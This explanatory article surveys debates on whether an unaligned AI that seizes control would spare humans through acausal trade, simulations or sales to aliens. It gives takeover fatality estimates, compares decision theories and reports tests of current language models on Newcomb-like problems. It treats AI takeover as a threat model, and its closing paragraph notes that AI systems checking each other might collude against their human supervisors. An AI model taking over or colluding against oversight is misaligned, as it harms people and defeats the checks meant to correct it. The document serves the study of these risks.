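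He estimates that if the AI's later expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover would still kill about a quarter of people on average. His estimate isn't higher partly because human coups usually kill only a small fraction of the population. Commenters questioned the comparison because coup leaders usually want subjects to rule and have to worry about sanctions if they kill too many people. An AI might not need subjects or trading partners.

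### Whether survivors would keep their word

Survivors might refuse to trade even if they have enough resources. Soares guessed that one big universe is more than twice as enjoyable as two small ones, which would make even a one-for-one exchange a bad deal. Matolcsi replied that the scheme needs only a small group willing to contribute from their own share. He also thought that anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children should admit it if they wouldn't give up a billionth of humanity's future resources to reduce the risk.

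A commenter doubted that promises made today would be kept, just as an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought the adult would usually honour a solemn vow that covered only a hundred-millionth of the money. The commenter answered that small sums seem trivial to the rich partly because they run out of good things to buy. Descendants who could turn every extra planet into something they valued might feel the loss much more.

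Another commenter suggested that a young AI wouldn't know whether the survivors would keep their word, so it would assume a 50% chance that they would. The survivors would then only have to offer twice as much, which matters little unless they are so rare that they could barely offer enough to begin with.

### Rival bids

The paperclip-maker may receive other offers. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip-maker turns its own last planet into staples. If that AI's branch has more measure than the human survivors' branch, the AI's offer is worth more than the humans' offer.

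An offer like this could mean humans have to offer more for Earth, but it wouldn't rule out a deal. If the paperclip-maker can exchange any planet for two planets' worth of paperclips elsewhere, sparing Earth loses it two planets' worth of paperclips instead of one. But the staple-maker doesn't need Earth in particular, and the paperclip-maker has plenty of other planets to trade. Humans would therefore be hard to outbid for Earth, as in Matolcsi's reply about rival simulators.

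Bidders who do want humans could be a greater problem. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested that some might prefer a pristine copy of humanity in storage to one that had developed for millions of years in poor conditions. Others might want to keep people in a pleasant zoo. An AI that didn't yet know who was bidding could scan everyone's brain and store the results so that it could sell to the widest range of buyers. It could still rebuild the solar system later if a buyer asked.

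Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people considered as bad as death. He expected many of those who paid to be motivated by what people actually want. The commenter wasn't convinced, and compared the respect aliens might have for human wishes to the respect humans have for trees.

### Sale to nearby aliens

Soares thinks it is more likely that the AI keeps copies of people's brain states and sells them to aliens it meets as it spreads through space. This would be a more ordinary transaction than acausal trade, because the buyer and seller are in contact. Each can inspect what it receives.

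An example shows why he thought Matolcsi's scheme amounted to such a sale. Simulators who use real civilisations could hide from an AI, wait for it to give one star to its makers, and then give it two in return. They could instead reveal themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers another. In both cases the AI gains one star, its makers gain one, and the simulators give up two.

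The sale works only if the AI expects buyers and so keeps the copies, possibly for a very long time. If the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, the two sides would take about 50 million years to meet, even travelling at nearly the speed of light.

Soares expects the outcome to be weird rather than nice. Some aliens might buy humans because they would want the same done for themselves. But when people say they would rescue aliens from an AI and treat them well, their motive is kindness, and they don't usually add that the aliens must have been willing to do the same for humans. Soares therefore thinks that what happens to humans could depend largely on the whims of whoever buys them. He doesn't estimate how many aliens there are or what they want, and he advises expecting "oblivion".

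Matolcsi accepted that the descendants might buy real civilisations, but wanted them to run artificial simulations too. An AI may eventually notice that there are no friendly aliens within reach, but it still has some reason to spare people if it knows that civilisations also run artificial simulations.

### How much weight these trades deserve

Matolcsi concluded in 2024 that he had a "pretty strong case" against being more than 80% sure that AI will kill literally everyone. A commenter who agreed that such trades could work still thought they shouldn't change what anyone does now. Trade can multiply humanity's successes across worlds, but humans who succeed in no world have nothing to offer, so the best policy is still to succeed in as many worlds as possible.

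Greenblatt gave more detailed estimates in September 2025, in what he called "pretty low-effort notes". If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He sees about a 70% chance that the AIs will have at least a small motive to keep people alive and that this motive will be enough to protect most people from industrial expansion. When a commenter asked where that motive would come from, he suggested "maybe 60% trade, 40% intrinsic", where trade includes deals with aliens the AIs meet.

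In a later comment, he gave about a 75% chance that trade would make it worthwhile for AIs to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping humans alive. By Ord's figure, that would cover a delay of about six months. But the estimate assumes that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody is offering them more for a different outcome. He gave about a 35% chance that AIs would spend that much out of their own kindness. He agreed that the two estimates are linked, because both would be lower if humans wouldn't care about rescuing one another after careful thought. He had also become less optimistic overall, and raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25% to 35%.

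The commenter who had suggested the zoo would have put the chance that trade saves people from something like death below 1%, if not for doubts about whether anyone understands the subject well enough. This contradicts the zoo suggestion less than it seems to, because the commenter mostly doubted Greenblatt's assumption that nobody would pay more for a different outcome. Greenblatt expects those who care about humans to want them alive and on their own terms, while the commenter sees that as one narrow preference among a great many. Both rely on intuition about bidders nobody has observed.

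## Which decision theories support the deal

Greenblatt's estimates assume that the AIs care about acausal trade at all. Whether they would depends on how they make decisions.

Suppose an unaligned AI has taken over Earth and can either spare it or turn it into paperclips. Half of all civilisations have lost control of an AI in this way. The other half kept control, and each of them will make ten planets' worth of paperclips in its own world if AIs like this one spare their humans. By sparing Earth, the AI gives up one planet's worth of paperclips.

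### One planet, four theories

Suppose an AI is certain its Earth is real. The winners are in other worlds, where they predict what the AI will do and reward it only if they expect it to spare people.

A CDT agent takes Earth. It can't affect the winners, so sparing Earth loses it one planet and gains it nothing, even if they offer ten million planets in return.

An EDT agent considers d, how much more likely payment is if it spares Earth than if it doesn't. There is one winner for each lost world, so the agent spares Earth when 10 × d exceeds 1, that is, when d is greater than ten percentage points.

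An FDT agent does the same calculation but counts only the dependence that comes from the winners modelling how it decides. Suppose instead that the winners don't predict anything. Kind species tend to build AIs that spare people, and when kind species win, they give planets to AIs regardless of what those AIs did. On the standard reading, an EDT agent spares Earth because doing so is evidence that it will receive planets, while an FDT agent takes Earth because its choice doesn't affect whether it receives them.

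Being updateless makes a difference if the AI learns that there are no winners anywhere. An EDT agent then takes Earth, since nobody can reward it for sparing the planet. An updateless agent still spares Earth if the deal looked good before it learned this.

A CDT agent accepts the deal only if it thinks it might be in one of the winners' simulations. The simulators would then be watching it, so sparing Earth could cause them to reward it. As before, it must think the chance that it is in a simulation is above one in eleven.

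The last column of the table combines FDT with updatelessness, because an updateless agent still needs some way to compare policies.

| What the AI believes | CDT | EDT | FDT | Updateless FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth is real, and winners elsewhere predict its choice | Takes Earth | Spares it | Spares it | Spares it |
| Earth may well be one of the winners' simulations | Spares it | Spares it | Spares it | Spares it |
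| Earth is real, and mercy and gifts only share a cause | Takes Earth | Spares it | Takes Earth | Takes Earth |
| Earth is real, and there are no winners | Takes Earth | Takes Earth | Takes Earth | Spares it |

The winners' decision theory matters too. A winner that follows CDT has no reason to run simulations for the sake of people on a lost Earth, however much it cares about them, because nothing it does can affect them. A simulation can persuade a CDT agent to accept the deal, but the agent offering it must follow a different theory.

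The post *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* is more optimistic. It argues that trade should happen if some powerful agents follow CDT, EDT or an updateless theory, because even CDT allows trade through simulations and the others seem to favour acausal trade. A commenter replied that every existing theory may have serious flaws, and that people probably haven't yet considered all the plausible ones, since nobody in the first half century of decision theory thought updatelessness was worth investigating. Even if the post is right about trade in general, saving Earth requires the particular AI that conquers it to accept the deal.

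### Whether the number of simulations matters

In Matolcsi's example, half of civilisations succeed and each of those runs two simulations, so the AI has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. If it spares Earth, it expects to gain 6.7 planets and lose a third of a planet.

More simulations would make the AI more confident that it was in one. But Soares, Lucius Bushnaq and Oliver Habryka, commenting on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, thought that this shouldn't affect an AI that cares about the whole of reality, because its goal depends on the number of paperclips rather than the number of copies of itself.

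Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose each winner has 20 planets to give away and divides them equally among its simulations:

| Simulations per winner | Planets paid in each | Chance the AI is in one | Expected gain from sparing Earth | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 67% | 6.7 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 99.95% | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

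The gain is 20 times the loss in every row, even for a CDT agent, as long as it values planets in proportion to their number. Extra simulations help only if the winners also give up more in total.

Soares gave an example in which humanity survives in one branch in a billion and simulates the AI a trillion times there. The AI would be 1,000 times as likely to be in a simulation as in reality. Soares said it should still take the universe in front of it, because everything the survivors owned would be worth only a billionth as much. Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for one planet, not the universe. Soares agreed that this could make the deal worthwhile, but still thought the number of simulations made no difference.

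Bushnaq added that the AI could run simulations too after winning, to reassure its younger self. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of winning and would run a million simulations if it did. If the AI ran about 190,000 whenever it won, its younger self would think there was only a 5% chance of being in a human-run simulation. Ten planets would then be too few to make sparing Earth worthwhile, assuming that sparing it also lost the AI a planet in its own simulations.

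Bushnaq doubted that this arms race would happen. He compared the situation to Alice and Bob negotiating over a pie that Alice would almost certainly win in a fight. Bob can expect a share roughly proportional to his small chance of winning, and simulating Alice doesn't increase that share. Bushnaq didn't know whether humanity's share would be enough for a year of survival or a billion years. Greenblatt thought that one part in 100 million of the expected resources should be enough to keep people from being killed.

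Habryka called the simulations "mostly a distraction" from a trade that could work without them. Matolcsi agreed that a consistent maximiser would be indifferent between a million simulations that offer ten planets each and one that offers ten million. But he thought the others were too confident that the first AI to take over would reason like that. It might be more like a person who ignores a tiny chance of an enormous prize but behaves well when somebody is almost certainly watching. Running more simulations would take few extra resources, so he would run them in case the AI was like this.

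He also thought the AI might follow something like CDT, which he considered very common among humans. Habryka disagreed, saying that people's responses to threats show they don't follow CDT.

Greenblatt saw a different problem with relying on a CDT agent. If simulations can influence the agent, other civilisations can use simulations to take everything it has, and humans would then have to bargain with those civilisations. Matolcsi hoped that humans would be the first simulators the AI thought of, so that it would make its concession to them before anybody else exploited it.

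### Offers and threats

An agent that refuses an offer is no worse off than if nobody had approached it. Refusing a threat does leave the agent worse off, but the threatener would have no reason to make the threat if they knew the agent would refuse.

By this test, Matolcsi's scheme is an offer to an AI that wants paperclips. The simulations use the winners' own resources, so an AI that refuses loses nothing it would otherwise have had. Nelson's 2007 plan to shut down disobedient AIs was a threat to an AI that wanted to finish its calculation.

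The same scheme can be an offer to one AI and a threat to another. Suppose an AI cares about what share of its copies get what they want. Without simulations, all the copies are real and get what they want by taking Earth. With two simulations for each real copy, two thirds of the copies are simulated and lose almost everything if they take Earth. The AI would have been better off if nobody had simulated it, so Soares considers this a threat that a sane reasoner would ignore. Greenblatt agrees that it could be a threat, but thinks people could probably reach a deal with AIs that would be happy to be simulated in return for enough of what they want.

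The distinction between threats and offers matters more under some decision theories than others. A CDT agent gives in to any threat it expects the other side to carry out, because resisting has worse consequences once the threat exists. An FDT or updateless agent considers whether anyone would have threatened it knowing it would refuse. It can therefore do better by refusing threats and accepting offers, so payers who want to deal with it have to make a real offer.

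Another commenter thought even an offer would be unfair because the simulators know which world the AI is in and the AI doesn't. The commenter compared this to proposing a bet on a coin toss after seeing the result. Someone who has seen the coin will propose only bets that they win, but Matolcsi's simulators approach the AI only in the worlds where it gets something in return. In the worlds where the AI gives up a planet for nothing, nobody is there to take advantage of its ignorance.

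### Paying counterparts that don't exist

In the coin-toss deal called *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor gives an AI ten planets on heads, but only if the AI would have handed over one planet on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the planet. An updateless agent hands it over even though it has already lost the toss.

Before the toss, a policy of giving up a planet on tails is worth 4.5 planets on average, since the AI has an even chance of gaining ten or losing one. After tails, the AI can only lose a planet by going through with it, so CDT and EDT agents that have seen the coin refuse. Greenblatt expects FDT agents to give up the planet, because he understands FDT to include updatelessness.

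If there are many worlds, the lost Earths exist, so winners who keep the deal do so for the sake of someone real. If there is only one world and humanity has won it, no lost Earth exists, and the winners are in the same position as the AI that has seen tails. So is an AI that knows it has conquered the only Earth, because there are no winners to keep their side of the deal.

The case for paying is that agents who pay do better on average across the situations they might have faced. Soares doesn't think paying requires a promise. He would pay the driver who rescued him in Parfit's hitchhiker because, when he imagines not paying at the cash machine, he imagines dying in the desert. He expects some competent civilisations to reason similarly about histories in which they failed. They wouldn't treat any one branch as specially real, and they would prefer the overall outcome in which successful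 branches give up a little and everybody lives.

Anthony DiGiovanni cares only about the real world. He thinks people usually justify acting for the sake of imaginary worlds by saying that a rational agent's choices should be consistent over time. He sees no independent reason to accept that requirement, and thinks it would be a mistake to pretend to have different preferences.

Wei Dai was puzzled that DiGiovanni's earlier self would ever want to overrule his later self, since if there is only one real world, the later self knows more about it. DiGiovanni replied that the two have different incentives. Someone already at the cash machine is better off keeping the money, while someone still in the desert is better off if the driver predicts payment. Both agree that being predictable can help, but disagree about whether that gives the person at the cash machine a reason to pay.

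Wei Dai himself no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory. He still considers it better than any other specific approach he knows, but it has many open problems.

One of these concerns facts that an agent could work out by thinking. Greenblatt suggested replacing the coin with the 20th digit of pi, which the agent could look up. Soares said that the predictor in such a case is paying the agent to make a choice that doesn't depend on the digit. The agent should accept if the payment is worth more than it loses by ignoring that fact. It loses very little by ignoring a late digit of pi, but it could lose a lot by ignoring a fact closely tied to how it thinks, so it should usually refuse deals of the second kind. Soares thinks this is why competent civilisations would be wary of an insurance pool that asks them to ignore their own competence.

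An AI that shares DiGiovanni's values could still spare Earth because it might be in a simulation, or because it thinks other branches are real and cares about them. It would need to be updateless only if the counterpart in the deal were not real.

### Whether winners would pay once they were safe

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris advised Matolcsi not to commit to the scheme. He suggested committing only to think carefully about it after humanity had succeeded, and to carry it out if it still seemed good. He thinks acausal trade could be very frightening, so he doesn't want people to bind themselves unnecessarily. An agent that has promised to honour every such deal might also have to honour one that turns out to be extortion.

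Wei Dai doubts that such a commitment is possible, because nothing people do today could bind their distant successors. He thinks that if those successors follow something like updateless decision theory, they will do so because they believe it is right.

Matolcsi wanted to commit to the deal because he feared that his future self, once safe, would think carefully and decide against it. But he accepted that a blanket promise was dangerous until people understood how to handle blackmail.

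He settled on a weaker promise. If humanity wins and he is still alive, he will remember how frightening the time before was. He will then argue for something like the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it, provided that it uses only a small fraction of what humanity has won and nobody has found a new reason against it. He asked others who share his worry to say the same in the comments.

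Greenblatt thought a binding commitment mattered only under narrow assumptions. A CDT agent sees no point in influencing distant civilisations, and an updateless agent will keep its side of the deal without a promise. An EDT agent that cares about other universes as much as its own can also wait and do so later. But an EDT agent that cares more about its own universe has a reason to commit before it knows whether it will win, because its commitment is evidence that similar civilisations will commit to saving it, and it no longer needs them once it has won.

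Winners might also free-ride. A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* pointed out that a civilisation can simulate only a sample of the others and must deal with the rest using statistics. It could therefore benefit from their generosity without contributing, and if enough civilisations did this, trade might break down. The post's author replied that if each civilisation simulated a million others, each would also be simulated about a million times, so civilisations could reward only those they saw rewarding others. The author thought this could be stable but wasn't sure anyone could bring it about.

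### Choosing before it can predict

Even an AI with a suitable decision theory may have to decide whether to spare people before it can predict distant payers well, as Greenblatt worried.

The two versions of the deal therefore suit AIs at different stages of development. Matolcsi's simulations work best on an early AI that can't yet recognize them as simulations and only has to judge whether somebody might be testing it. A trade without simulations works best with a mature AI that can predict its counterparts well, but the people the trade was supposed to spare may be dead by the time an AI can do that.

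A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* suggested that the AI could keep people alive until it was clever enough to judge the trade. If the trade was worthless, it could then kill them, having lost little sunlight. Another commenter answered that most of the AI's loss comes from keeping people alive and well while it is still growing, and only a small part from lost sunlight. By the time it decides, it has already lost most of what killing them at the start would have saved.

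### How present AI systems reason

Nobody can test how a future AI would respond to this deal, but researchers have tested language models on related problems. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in December 2024 that models that scored better on decision theory questions and general ability tests were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

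The post also describes an informal test of seven models in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. The author then asked whether they would change their answer if the large prize were $1,001 instead of $1 million. One model declined to give a personal answer, and two others, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes.

The author suggested that the models that switched were not reasoning from principle, but an EDT agent might switch too. DeepSeek assumed a predictor that is right 99% of the time, which makes one box worth about $991 on average and both boxes about $1,010. With prizes this close, one-boxing is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok did the same calculation and still took one box, which is harder to justify on any of these theories.

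All the models that answered a question about the smoking lesion chose to smoke, though Kimi had low confidence in its answer. That choice fits FDT, but also CDT and refined versions of EDT. The author asked only a few questions and warned that the wording may have influenced the answers.

A larger test, DTBench, separates skill from preference. Epoch AI describes it as a set of 537 multiple-choice questions from Redwood Research, most written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, for example on whether to take one box. A model could do well on the first set and still prefer CDT.

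A question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests a model's skill by asking whether Alice, who is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask. The mask could help if Alice follows EDT, because once she sees the money she no longer has a reason to leave either box behind.

The same work reports that language models can become more cooperative when they receive a signal that their counterpart resembles them. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time.

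Training can also change which theory a model favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which the language model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself and was trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory. A developer could therefore push a model towards CDT without intending to. A model's answers about decision theory may still differ from how it would act with a planet at stake.

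These tendencies also matter for oversight because some safety proposals have AI systems check one another's work, which is less reliable if the systems cooperate against their human supervisors. But researchers who want to measure and improve how AI systems reason about decision theory worry that CDT would make these systems worse at beneficial cooperation and easier to exploit.
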